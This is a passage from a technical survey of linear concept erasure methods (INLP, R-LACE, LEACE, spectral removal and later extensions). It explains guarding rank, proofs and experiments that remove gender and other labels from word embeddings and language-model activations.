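Let g be the "he" minus "she" direction, which determined the labels in that experiment. If the word vectors were Gaussian with overall covariance Σ, their covariance with the label would point along Σg, and a least-squares probe would point along Σ⁻¹Σg = g. The first probe would therefore find the direction that defines the label. Removing g would not hide the label, because the vectors' components in other directions are correlated with their component along g, but removing Σg would. This is an approximation, since word vectors are only roughly Gaussian and the original probes were support vector machines, but it accounts for why removing one probe direction after another takes many rounds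 and why removing a single, different direction can succeed.

### A puzzle about gender in GPT-2

A researcher working with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was surprised by the same problem and described it in an online forum post. A linear classifier using activations from the middle of the 48-layer version could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After the researcher projected out the classifier's direction, a new classifier still scored 90%.

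The researcher then trained a projection and a classifier against each other, so that the projection learned to make the classifier fail. This adversarial method also removed only one direction, but accuracy fell to about 50%. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the one removed earlier, an angle of about 53 degrees.

Removing the adversarial direction also changed the model's output more than removing the classifier's direction did. On a scale where 0 means no gender bias in the choice of pronouns and 1 is the maximum, GPT-2 started at 0.87. Removing the classifier's direction lowered the score to 0.82, and removing the adversarial direction lowered it to 0.73. When the researcher reversed each activation's component along the direction instead of deleting it, the scores were 0.68 for the classifier's direction and −0.29 for the adversarial one, which means the second reversal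 flipped the bias. Some of the effect may have been general damage, because the adversarial edit impaired the output on every topic in the smaller model GPT-Neo-125M.

The post originally reversed its descriptions of the two directions because the researcher had swapped the titles of two plots. After the correction, the classifier's direction had clean separation and the adversarial method's direction had a large difference between the averages, as the Gaussian model predicts. In that model, Σ⁻¹δ gives the cleanest separation relative to the noise, and δ gives the largest difference.

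A later comparison supports this reading. In a follow-up post, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, looked for gender directions in GPT-J-6B by swapping one component of the activations between paired sentences, such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is". Swapping the component along a probe's direction had little effect on the model's predictions. Swapping along the adversarial direction worked relatively well, even on French sentences when the direction had been trained only on English. After further experiments, Fabien commented that the mean difference was in practice close to the adversarial direction and took much less compute to find. If the two were also close in GPT-2, the cosine of 0.6 implies that removing the classifier's direction left about 80% of the length of the mean difference.

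Readers of the original post suggested other causes, including dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might lead it to store information redundantly. The researcher found a similar pattern in GPT-Neo-125M, which was probably trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the main reason. Left-wing versus right-wing politics gave the same result as gender.

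The researcher eventually accepted the explanation from Haghighatkhah and colleagues that a classifier's direction depends only on points near the boundary. Taken literally, this describes a support vector machine on separable classes better than it describes this experiment, which used another type of linear classifier on classes that overlapped slightly. But logistic regression has a milder form of the same tendency, because examples it already classifies with confidence contribute little to training. The covariance argument also applies to overlapping classes, and it doesn't depend on points near the boundary having a special role.

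Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP paper, replied that the result had surprised his team as well. They had started work on the adversarial method hoping to prove that INLP was optimal, but found that it was not optimal for classification. He added that INLP has to remove many dimensions even when the probes are scored on their own training data, so poor generalization to new examples cannot be the only reason the loop removes too little. In the Gaussian calculation, too, the refitted probe scores 68.0% even though Σ and δ are known exactly.

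## Adversarial removal of a subspace of chosen rank

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) came out of Ravfogel's attempt to prove INLP optimal. INLP removes one probe direction at a time until new probes fail, whereas R-LACE fixes the number of dimensions, k, in advance and searches for the k-dimensional subspace whose removal most reduces the performance of the best refitted probe. Running R-LACE for different values of k gives a direct estimate of the guarding rank.

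### The game

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues describe the search as a game with two players. An adversary picks an orthogonal projection P that removes k dimensions. A predictor then picks probe weights θ for the projected activations. With N activations xₙ and labels yₙ, the game is

max over P, min over θ, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g(θ·Pxₙ)),

where ℓ is the loss and g turns the probe's score into a prediction. The predictor minimises the loss, and the adversary makes that minimum as high as it can.

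The order of the moves matters. Here the predictor moves second and knows P, so it corresponds to a refitted probe. The first version of the paper had the predictor move first, on the grounds that the game was convex in θ and concave in P, which would make the order irrelevant. David Schneider-Joseph, who co-wrote LEACE, pointed out that the game is convex in both, and the revised paper has the adversary move first.

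If the predictor moved first, its probe would be fixed before the adversary chose what to remove. The adversary could then project out whatever θ the predictor had chosen, so removing one dimension would appear to be enough for every concept. The correction changes how the paper states the game but not the training procedure, in which the two players take turns.

### The relaxation and the algorithm

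Gradient methods cannot easily search the set of projections because the set isn't convex, so a weighted average of two projections need not be a projection. In two dimensions, for example, one projection deletes the first coordinate and another deletes the second. Their average halves both coordinates without deleting either.

R-LACE therefore searches the Fantope, the smallest convex set that contains all the projections. The part to be removed is R = I − P. For a true projection, k eigenvalues of R are one and the others are zero. In the Fantope, each eigenvalue can be anything from zero to one, provided that they add up to k, so the adversary can remove some directions partially.

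```
input: activations x, labels y, number of dimensions k

theta = starting weights
R = a starting matrix in the Fantope

repeat:
    compute the loss of theta on x - R x, for a batch of examples
    move theta one step in the direction that lowers the loss
    compute the loss again
    move R one step in the direction that raises the loss
    replace R with the nearest matrix in the Fantope
    every 1,000 batches: hold R fixed, train the probe to convergence,
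        and record its loss

take the R with the highest recorded loss
return the projection that removes its k leading eigenvectors
```

To return R to the Fantope, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every eigenvalue and clips the results to between zero and one, choosing the amount so that the clipped values sum to k. For example, if k is one and R has eigenvalues 1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 after a step, subtracting 0.45 gives 0.85, 0.15 and -0.05. The negative value is clipped to zero, and the three values then sum to one.

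The last line of the algorithm is necessary because a refitted probe can undo a partial removal. If R removes 85% of a component, a new probe can multiply its weight on the remaining 15% and predict the label as well as before. R-LACE therefore completely removes the components along the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In a run on GloVe with k = 6, six eigenvalues were already close to one and the rest close to zero, so rounding them to one and zero changed little.

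In principle, then, the relaxation does not change the best achievable result. A probe with unlimited weights can still use any direction whose eigenvalue is below one, and a matrix in the Fantope has at most k eigenvalues equal to one, so no such matrix can do better than the best projection.

The same fact makes training difficult. Once the probe has fully converged, removing slightly more of a direction doesn't change the loss the probe can reach, so the adversary has no gradient to follow. R-LACE avoids this by alternating single steps of the probe and the adversary, so that the adversary is updated against a probe that is still learning. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this procedure isn't guaranteed to converge, and that solving games of this kind is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient algorithm solves all of them.

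### Finding the smallest sufficient rank

The researcher sets k before running R-LACE. To estimate the guarding rank, the researcher runs the whole procedure separately for each value of k, trains new probes on each result and takes the smallest k at which the probes do no better than guessing the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues tried values of k up to 20 on GloVe and up to 100 on BERT.

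Each run starts from scratch, so the subspace for k = 2 need not contain the one for k = 1. INLP, by contrast, never restores a direction it has removed, so a poor first choice permanently adds to the removed rank.

If new probes fail after a researcher removes a subspace of rank k, the guarding rank for that data and type of probe is at most k, however the researcher found the subspace. If new probes still succeed, there may be no suitable subspace of rank k, or the search may have missed it. The result is clearest when probes fail at k = 1, because the only smaller removal is to remove nothing.

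### Why INLP is not minimal for linear regression

For least-squares regression, R-LACE can compute the best single direction to remove without a search. This direction is Xᵀy, which is proportional to the covariance between the centered activations X and the labels y.

Removing the direction Xᵀy makes the projected covariance PXᵀy zero. The gradient of the squared error at θ = 0 is −2PXᵀy, so it is also zero, and θ = 0 is a minimum because the squared error is convex. The best probe therefore does not use the activations, and its loss is ‖y‖², the sum of the squared labels. No projection can force a higher loss, because the predictor can always choose θ = 0. The value of the game is thus ‖y‖², and removing more than one dimension cannot raise the loss further.

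INLP instead removes the least-squares weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Unless these are parallel to Xᵀy, a refitted probe can bring the loss below ‖y‖².

Four points show the difference. Let (2, 0) and (0, 1) have the label 1, and let (−2, 0) and (0, −1) have the label −1. The least-squares weights are (0.5, 1), which predict every label exactly, while Xᵀy points along (2, 1). The best constant guess has a loss of 4. After INLP removes (0.5, 1), a refitted probe lowers the loss to about 2.94. If (2, 1) is removed instead, the remaining direction is (1, −2). Each class then has one point whose dot product with (1, −2) is 2 and one whose dot product is −2, so the loss stays at 4.

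INLP is optimal when the probe's objective is a Rayleigh quotient, a ratio that is largest along the leading eigenvector of some matrix. The best k-dimensional subspace is then spanned by the k leading eigenvectors, and removing them one at a time gives the same subspace as a joint search. Partial least squares has such an objective, since its probe is the unit vector with the greatest covariance with the label. The matrix is XᵀyyᵀX, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is Xᵀy, so INLP removes the right direction in its first round. Principal component analysis also maximizes a Rayleigh quotient.

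Logistic regression has no such closed form in the paper, so the comparison there rests on experiments.

### Experiments on words, biographies and faces

In their GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues reused the male-biased and female-biased words from the INLP study but dropped the neutral class. Before any removal, logistic regression recovered the labels almost perfectly. After R-LACE removed one dimension, accuracy fell close to 50%. After INLP removed 20, accuracy was still above the majority-class level. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had needed 14 INLP rounds in their two-class version of this task, so the erasure count differs even between two studies of the same words.

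The team also tried an older method that takes the difference between the words in each of ten pairs, such as "woman" and "man", and removes the principal components of those differences. Removing up to ten components had no significant effect on the accuracy of gender prediction.

Before the rank-one removal, clustering the words by similarity reproduced the gender labels exactly, but afterwards the match was much weaker. Scores on the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks, for instance, whether men's names lie closer to science words than women's names do, also fell. In three versions of the test, they dropped from between 1.57 and 1.69 to about 0.8. The correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell only slightly, from 0.399 to 0.392.

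The second experiment used the biographies from the INLP study, with activations from an unmodified BERT reduced to 300 dimensions. Guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. The revised paper gives these results:

| Method | Removed rank | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.84% | 79.91% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.16% | 79.21% |
| R-LACE | 50 | 53.24% | 76.73% |
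| INLP | 1 | 99.30% | 79.58% |
| INLP | 50 | 51.95% | 71.27% |

The 2022 version had slightly different numbers. R-LACE reduced gender accuracy from 99.32% to 52.48% at rank 1. INLP reduced it to 53.21% at rank 100, but also reduced profession accuracy from 79.14% to 71.94%.

Both versions show that overcounting a concept's directions does practical harm. R-LACE hid gender while lowering profession accuracy by less than one point, whereas removing INLP's 50 dimensions lowered it by more than eight. The number of dimensions explains only part of the difference, since R-LACE at rank 50 lowered accuracy by only about three points. INLP may do more damage at the same rank because each of its directions predicts gender, and such directions probably also carry information about professions with an uneven gender balance.

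R-LACE hid gender more efficiently than INLP, but it made the profession classifier only slightly fairer than INLP did. The gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.029 to 0.020 with R-LACE at rank 1 and to 0.022 with INLP at rank 50.

With BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, removing one dimension with R-LACE again reduced gender accuracy to the majority level (53.6%), while removing 100 with INLP left it at 62.8%. The table's figure for gender accuracy before any removal, 85.4%, looks wrong, because accuracy is 96.3% after INLP removes one dimension. Removing a direction cannot improve the accuracy of the best linear probe, so the first probe was probably poorly trained.

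The same experiment included an older adversarial approach, which trains the network itself to defeat a gender classifier. By the end of training, that classifier performed near chance, but newly trained classifiers recovered gender with 98% to 99% accuracy. R-LACE avoids this problem because it chooses its final subspace by training the probe to convergence.

A third experiment applied R-LACE to the pixels of small face photographs, with labels such as smiling, bald or wearing glasses. Removing one dimension per label was enough to bring accuracy to less than one point above the majority level for all six labels. In the sunglasses case, the edit sometimes added sunglasses to every face. A probe can't recover a label when all the images look the same in that respect, even if the concept is still visible.

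All these labels have two values, so the experiments cannot show that concepts in general have rank one. *LEACE* later proved that removing one dimension is always enough to hide a two-valued label from linear probes.

### How far to trust the estimate

R-LACE estimates the guarding rank more precisely than INLP because it searches for that rank directly. The INLP count also depends on how noise is distributed across the activations, as the Gaussian calculations showed. But the R-LACE result depends on how well the optimisation works. It needs a learning rate, a batch size and a stopping time, and Ravfogel and colleagues chose some of these on held-out data. If R-LACE fails at k = 3 and succeeds at k = 4, a better-tuned run might have succeeded at 3.

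For linear erasure, researchers can often avoid this problem by using a formula. The online announcement *LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)* describes LEACE as orders of magnitude faster than INLP and R-LACE, which both need gradient-based training. Researchers can also use a formula to check R-LACE, since the subspace found by search should not be larger than the one the formula gives.

The estimate also depends on the loss, though less than one might expect. Ravfogel and colleagues used logistic regression but say that any convex loss would work, including the one used in support vector machines. If the removal makes the class averages equal, linear probes fail under all of these losses.

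Accuracy, however, is not a convex loss. Suppose that after a removal, three positive examples have scores of −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three negative examples all have a score of 0. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression makes the same prediction for every example. Yet the rule "positive if the score is below −0.5" gets five of the six right. A researcher who searches for the most accurate cut-off can therefore find a signal in activations that meet the condition for linear guardedness, so whether the removal counts as complete depends on the test used.

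R-LACE also allows only orthogonal projections. For a two-valued label, this restriction doesn't affect the rank. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three closed-form erasers: mean projection, spectral attribute removal and LEACE. With two classes, all three delete the same single direction, the mean difference, but they differ in what they do to the rest of the activation.

In the earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.8, the classes differ only in the first coordinate, so an orthogonal projection turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂). LEACE turns it into (0.8h₂, h₂), replacing the first coordinate with its best estimate from the second. Both methods make the class averages equal, but the average squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1.36 for LEACE.

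Orthogonal projection can also damage other concepts. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two concepts whose directions have a cosine similarity of ρ. Projecting out one direction shrinks the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 80% at ρ = 0.6. A more general linear map can delete the first direction and preserve the second exactly, but it has to stretch some part of the space by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and about 7 at ρ = 0.99, so when two concepts nearly coincide, the more general map avoids shrinking the second direction but does damage by stretching the space.

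Later researchers have mostly treated R-LACE as a link between families of methods. Johansson describes it as combining linear projection with the adversarial training used in most early work on concept removal. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) score a concept by how much a fitted probe improves on the best constant guess, and treat erasure as reducing this score to zero. Their framework includes the R-LACE objective as a special case, and INLP is a counterpart that removes directions in sequence.

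### Nonlinear probes after a linear removal

None of these methods protects against nonlinear probes. After R-LACE removed one dimension from GloVe, logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender fell close to 50%. But a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to extend the game to nonlinear probes by expanding each activation into a longer list of features. For two coordinates, the list might contain a constant, both coordinates, their squares and their product. A linear probe on these six features can draw a curved boundary in the original two coordinates. If a label depends on the square of a coordinate, the adversary can hide the label by deleting that feature.

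Some useful feature lists are infinitely long, but the game uses only the dot products between them, which a function called a kernel can compute without writing the features out. The exact version is too slow for more than a few hundred examples, because its running time grows with the fourth power of their number. The researchers instead approximated the features with 1,024 numbers per word, played the linear game on those and removed one dimension. They then trained a neural network to make the corresponding change to the original word vectors.

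This worked fairly well against probes that used the same kernel as the removal. Their accuracy at predicting gender was above 99% with every kernel before the removal, and afterwards it averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian and 75% for Laplace. It fell to 49% for the sigmoid kernel, but that result means little, because a sigmoid probe also scored 49% after every other removal.

The protection did not carry over to other kernels. After removal with one polynomial kernel, a polynomial probe with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy. A small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the researchers had used for the removal. They had hoped to find a single feature space containing all the gender information, but concluded that exhaustive nonlinear erasure remained an open problem.

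The choice of kernel made almost no difference on the word association test. The score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one. Removal can therefore weaken the associations people worry about even when the label remains almost perfectly readable.

The kernel version also changes the meaning of rank. It removes one dimension from the space of 1,024 features, and the corresponding edit to the word vectors is nonlinear, so a rank of one doesn't mean that the concept occupies one dimension of the activations.

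*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) stays closer to the original question because its method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection of the activations themselves. The projection is trained to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer hides the concept more thoroughly but destroys more of the other information. Testing a range of values could give an estimate of the guarding rank under the strictest standard, statistical independence. LEOPARD's matching step doesn't explicitly make the class averages equal and can leave a linear trace, so the paper adds an orthogonal version of LEACE as a first stage.

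Classes with the same average can still differ in spread, which is one source of nonlinear information. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, deal with this by applying LEACE and then removing the two directions along which the classes differ most in spread. Together these steps delete at most three of the 768 to 5,376 dimensions in the models they tested.

Their best method, MANCE++, then edits the activations one by one. It repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and shifts each activation against the probe's gradient, but only along directions in which similar natural activations vary. In tests on 13 language models and 40 image attributes, it outperformed the strongest earlier nonlinear eraser when both were held to the same limits on damage to other concepts. Because each activation moves in its own direction, this last stage removes no common subspace, so there is no rank to compare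 with those removed by R-LACE or INLP.

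## Why the minimum rank follows the label

R-LACE needed only one dimension to hide gender in GloVe and in BERT, and one per label in the face photographs. *LEACE* proves that the smallest removal that defeats linear probes depends only on where the class averages lie. Two averages can differ along only one direction, so any other two-valued label would have given the same result, however the model stored the concept.

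### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that activations are linearly guarded exactly when all classes have the same average. To prove the first half, take any linear predictor Wh + b. A convex loss curves upwards, so the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of their average. This is Jensen's inequality. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction in class j is Wμⱼ + b, where μⱼ is the average activation of that class. Therefore

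average loss in class j ≥ ℓ(Wμⱼ + b, j).

If every μⱼ equals the overall average μ, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant guess Wμ + b. So no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess.

For the other half, suppose the average of class j differs from μ. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency, pⱼ. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class j is −pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), which is not zero. Moving those weights a small step along μⱼ − μ therefore gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant guess.

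The same vector measures covariance. Let zⱼ be 1 for examples in class j and 0 for all others. Then

Cov(h, zⱼ) = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ).

Placing these vectors side by side gives the cross-covariance matrix C, with one column per class. The averages are equal exactly when C is zero.

### From m classes to m − 1 dimensions

A linear map P changes C into PC, so it guards the label exactly when PC = 0, meaning that it sends every column of C to zero. The guarding rank is therefore the rank of C. With m classes, C has m columns, but they sum to zero because the frequency-weighted average of the class means is μ. The other columns determine the last one, so the rank is at most m − 1.

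With two classes, the mean difference is the only independent column. Removing it is enough whether the label affects one coordinate of Pythia-410M's hidden state or all 1,024.

The gap between LEACE and INLP grows with the number of classes. In the LEACE paper's experiment on removing part-of-speech information from BERT, which used 18 tags, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and new probes still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

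A guarding rank of 17 or one is not evidence about how the model represents the concept. Suppose we label each word in GloVe by flipping a coin. The average vectors of the two classes will differ slightly by chance, so on that dataset the meaningless label has a guarding rank of one, just like gender. Random labels with 18 categories would almost certainly have a guarding rank of 17.

For numerical labels, the theorem holds under squared error, and the cross-covariance matrix C has one column for each number in the label. Jin and colleagues note that C therefore has rank at most one when the label is coded as a single number. A single edit can then cancel the covariance, but this doesn't show that all the information the activations contain about the label lies in one direction.

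The bound also applies to the video models in which Joseph and colleagues trained up to 80 successive probes for motion direction. Each probe predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, so the label has two columns. Removing two dimensions at most would be enough to prevent any linear probe from doing better than a constant prediction under squared error, but that limit comes from how the researchers coded the angle.

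### The closed-form eraser

Many maps satisfy PC = 0, including the one that sends every activation to zero. LEACE uses the map that changes the activations least, as measured by average squared distance:

r(h) = h − A⁻¹QA(h − μ).

Here A is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σₕ of all the activations. Multiplying by A gives every direction variance one and makes perpendicular directions uncorrelated. Q then projects the whitened activation onto the space spanned by the columns of AC, which keeps only the part that covaries with the label. A⁻¹ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

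With two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), where w = Σₕ⁻¹δ.

The vector w points in the same direction as the least-squares probe, because including the variation between classes in the covariance changes only the length of w. LEACE measures each activation along w but subtracts along the mean difference δ, which makes it an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection measures and subtracts along the same direction.

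In an example from the paper's appendix, the label y and the coordinate h₁ are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and h₂ = h₁ + y. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ points along (0, 1), but the probe points along (−1, 1) because h₂ − h₁ equals y.

| Method | Measures along | Subtracts along | Average squared change | Best refitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
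| INLP, one round | w | w | 0.5 | 75% |
| Mean projection | δ | δ | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | w | δ | 1 | 50% |

INLP makes the smallest change but leaves the class averages different. Mean projection sets h₂ to zero. LEACE replaces h₂ with h₁, which keeps the part of h₂ unrelated to the label.

Oblique projections can lengthen activations as well as shorten them. When the LEACE team applied the formula at every layer, activations in some models grew without limit. They solved this by averaging the LEACE map with an orthogonal one where necessary. The average still guards the label, because both maps send C to zero.

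A researcher who knows the label of each activation at the time of the edit can make an even smaller change by shifting each class so that its average equals μ. This also hides the label from linear probes, usually without removing any dimensions. A guarding rank therefore applies only to edits that use the same map for every activation.

### Mean projection and INLP's extra rounds

Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced mean projection, which removes the difference between class means by orthogonal projection, before the LEACE theorem existed. Their method uses n − 1 projections for n classes, consistent with the later bound. In the three-class version of the GloVe experiment (male-biased, female-biased and neutral words), two projections reduced accuracy to about 34%, where chance is 33%. INLP needed 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

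Mean projection also disturbed the embeddings less than INLP did. It changed eight of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43.

But INLP seemed to have two advantages. It raised the correlation with human similarity ratings, while mean projection left it almost unchanged. "Null It Out", the paper that introduced INLP, suggested that the embeddings might have a large gender component unrelated to human judgments of similarity, so removing it would improve the match. INLP also lowered two of three word association scores further than mean projection did. Perhaps its extra rounds were removing subtler traces of gender.

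To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced the extra rounds with random projections, drawing directions from the span of the data and favouring those with more variance. They repeated each condition 500 times:

| Treatment | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| No removal | 0.373 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
| Eight INLP rounds, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
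| 35 INLP rounds | 0.489 |

The result for full INLP is within the 95% intervals of both mixed treatments. Random projections alone produced nearly two-thirds of the gain. INLP's gain came mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when probes for gender were already close to chance.

The association tests gave mostly similar results. Mean projection followed by random projections roughly matched INLP on two tests and came closer to the ideal score of zero on the third, where INLP had reversed the bias. Random projections alone slightly raised most of the scores, so the initial removal of gender did matter, but the later rounds had the effects expected from deleting almost any dimensions. A small neural network recovered gender no better after one mean projection (81.6%) than after 35 rounds of INLP (85.0%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the extra rounds removed hidden gender information.

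This matters for amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a property from a model and check whether performance drops. If the removal also makes random changes, those changes may cause the drop. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) therefore recommends these more targeted methods.

### Spectral removal and an extra dimension

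*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which extends the idea to labels with any number of columns. SAL uses a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix C to order directions by how strongly the activations covary with the label along them, then projects out the first k. If k equals the rank of C, the label is linearly guarded, and with two classes the result is the same as mean projection.

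In Shao and colleagues' own GloVe experiment, however, removing one direction did not change gender-prediction accuracy, and removing two lowered it to 50.2%. This appears to contradict the theorem, which requires removing only one.

The second dimension probably comes from uncentred data rather than from gender. The SAL algorithm averages the products of activations and labels, which gives a covariance only if the researcher first centres the data by subtracting the mean. Without centring, and with one label column per class, the two columns of the resulting matrix are proportional to the class averages. When these averages share a large common part, the first singular direction mostly reflects the position of the average word, and only the second separates male from female.

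### Equal averages do not prevent accurate classification

The theorem covers convex losses but not accuracy, so a cut-off can still separate classes with equal averages, as the earlier example with six points showed. The effect can be much larger. Suppose 99 positive examples score −1 and one scores 99, while 100 negative examples all score 0. Both classes average zero, yet the same cut-off at −0.5 classifies 199 of the 200 examples correctly. Logistic regression does not find this rule because any slope that favours the 99 ordinary examples adds a large loss on the outlier.

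Classes without outliers can show a milder version of this effect. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A cut-off at about 1.57 classifies 62% of examples correctly, although the best linear predictor under cross-entropy is still a constant.

Such data count as guarded under some definitions but not others. Both examples fail the accuracy standard that Ravfogel and colleagues set for INLP, but they pass under the definition in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), which measures how far the activations reduce cross-entropy. They also pass under the LEACE theorem.

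The bound of one dimension for two classes also depends on the convex loss. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a second method that replaces each class average with a Tukey median, a central point that outliers can't shift far. They proved that this is close to the best possible single projection in the worst case. They also proved that for some datasets with n points in d dimensions, any single projection leaves some linear classifier that makes only on the order of n/d errors. In hundreds of dimensions, that can be a very small share of the data, so a two-valued label can require more than one removal under the accuracy standard. One removal was enough for the GloVe data, where mean projection reduced accuracy to chance.

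Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal treatment. Linear guardedness implies that any linear score has the same average for men and women. But a classifier turns scores into decisions, and the gender gap in the biography experiment compares men and women within each profession. LEACE lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 with a profession classifier trained before the edit. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

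For nonlinear probes, there is no comparable limit based on the number of classes.

### One removed subspace, different effects

LEACE limits the overall size of the edit, but *Hidden not Deleted* points out that it is not guaranteed to preserve performance on other tasks. If the removed direction also helps a model predict professions, for example, the edit removes some of that information too.

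Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with SPLINCE, which removes the same subspace as LEACE but also keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen task exactly the same. With two yes-or-no labels, it deletes the mean difference for the concept and preserves the mean difference for the task. This is impossible if the two differences lie along the same line. Otherwise the guarding rank stays the same, because SPLINCE differs from LEACE only in how it changes the rest of the activation.

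Holstege and colleagues also proved that this choice makes no difference to a linear classifier refitted without regularization. If two projections remove the same subspace, as SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE do, an invertible linear map connects their outputs, so the refitted classifiers make identical predictions. The choice can matter when the refitting uses regularization, or when the later part of the model stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model.

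The team tested the frozen case on the last layer of three Llama models, using prompts about professions. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual gender score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to remove the first and keep the second. The results for Llama 3 8B show how much the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word multiplied when each score rose by one unit:

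| Edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the same single dimension and largely eliminated the stereotype effect, but the remaining factual effect was nearly four times as large with SPLINCE as with SAL. Knowing which dimension a method removed is therefore not enough to predict how the model will behave.

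Preserving a covariance doesn't preserve behaviour exactly. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE increased the factual effect from 15.71 to 24.27. It can also distort activations considerably, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

### What richer labels can reveal

The minimum rank becomes more informative when the label leaves room for several answers. Suppose a model represents the digits 0 to 9 with two coordinates, the digit n itself and a parity coordinate that is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. All ten digits are equally common. The guarding rank then depends on the question:

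| Label | Highest possible rank | Actual guarding rank |
|---|---|---|
| Is the digit at least 5? | 1 | 1 |
| The digit as a number, under squared error | 1 | 1 |
| The digit as one of ten classes | 9 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the label limits the minimum rank to one. In the third, the ten averages could have spanned nine dimensions but lie in a plane, which is a finding about the representation rather than a limit set by the label. The second row also shows how much a rank-one removal can miss. After the removal, no linear predictor of the number can achieve a lower squared error than a constant guess, but a refitted probe can still separate even digits from odd ones perfectly.

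Dividing a concept into sub-concepts can expose differences that cancel in the overall average. Suppose true statements differ from false ones by (1, 1) in geography and by (1, −1) in arithmetic. If the topics are equally common and balanced between true and false, the overall mean difference is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 1) in geography and (0, −1) in arithmetic. These cancel when the topics are pooled, but a probe trained only on geography can still use the geography difference. The two original within-topic differences have rank two, so hiding truth within each topic requires removing two dimensions.

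Haghighatkhah and colleagues did something similar with the biographies, computing a separate mean difference between men and women for each of the 28 professions. These differences can span at most 28 dimensions. INLP had run for 300 rounds on the same task with BERT. Profession accuracy after the two treatments differed by less than a point, and neither method was consistently better at reducing the gender gap across text representations.

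With real data, a researcher cannot read off the rank of C directly, because errors in the estimated averages almost always raise it to the highest value the label allows. Johansson showed that even mean projection makes the averages exactly equal only on the data used to fit it. The researcher therefore has to judge how many singular values are larger than chance would produce. Shuffled labels, like those in Kumar and Prasad's arithmetic study, provide a baseline for this, and would also catch the coin-flip label, whose single singular value would be no larger than those of other random labels.

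## How coordinates, sample size and stopping rules change the count

An invertible change of coordinates, which mixes or rescales the activations, cannot make two different class averages equal, so the guarding rank of a yes-or-no label stays at one. The erasure count, however, can double under such a change, as Jin and colleagues proved in August 2026, even though the concept, the labels and the information in the activations stay the same. With real data, the count also depends on the number of examples and the stopping rule.

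### One concept in many sets of coordinates

The proof takes two independent random numbers, S and N, each from a bell curve with a variance of one. The label is the sign of S, and the activations are

X = (S + aN, N).

The number a, called the shear, sets how much of N is added to the first coordinate. The earlier example (S + N, N) is the case a = 1. The sufficient dimension and the guarding rank are both one for every a.

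The direction to remove is (1, 0), but a least-squares probe points along (1, −a), so the two agree only when a is zero. At any other value, removing the probe's direction leaves the direction (a, 1), along which the score of an activation is proportional to

aS + (1 + a²)N.

This still contains S, so a second probe works, and removing its direction leaves nothing. The count is one when a = 0 and two for any other value of a. Adding a ridge penalty of strength λ changes the probe's direction to (1 + λ, −a) but doesn't change either count.

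The count jumps to two at any nonzero shear, even one in a million, because the loop in the theorem stops only when a new probe's weights are exactly zero. The signal behind the second probe grows smoothly. Its size is the residual R², the share of the label's variance that the best linear predictor still explains:

R² = (2/π)a² / (a² + (a² + 1 + λ)²).

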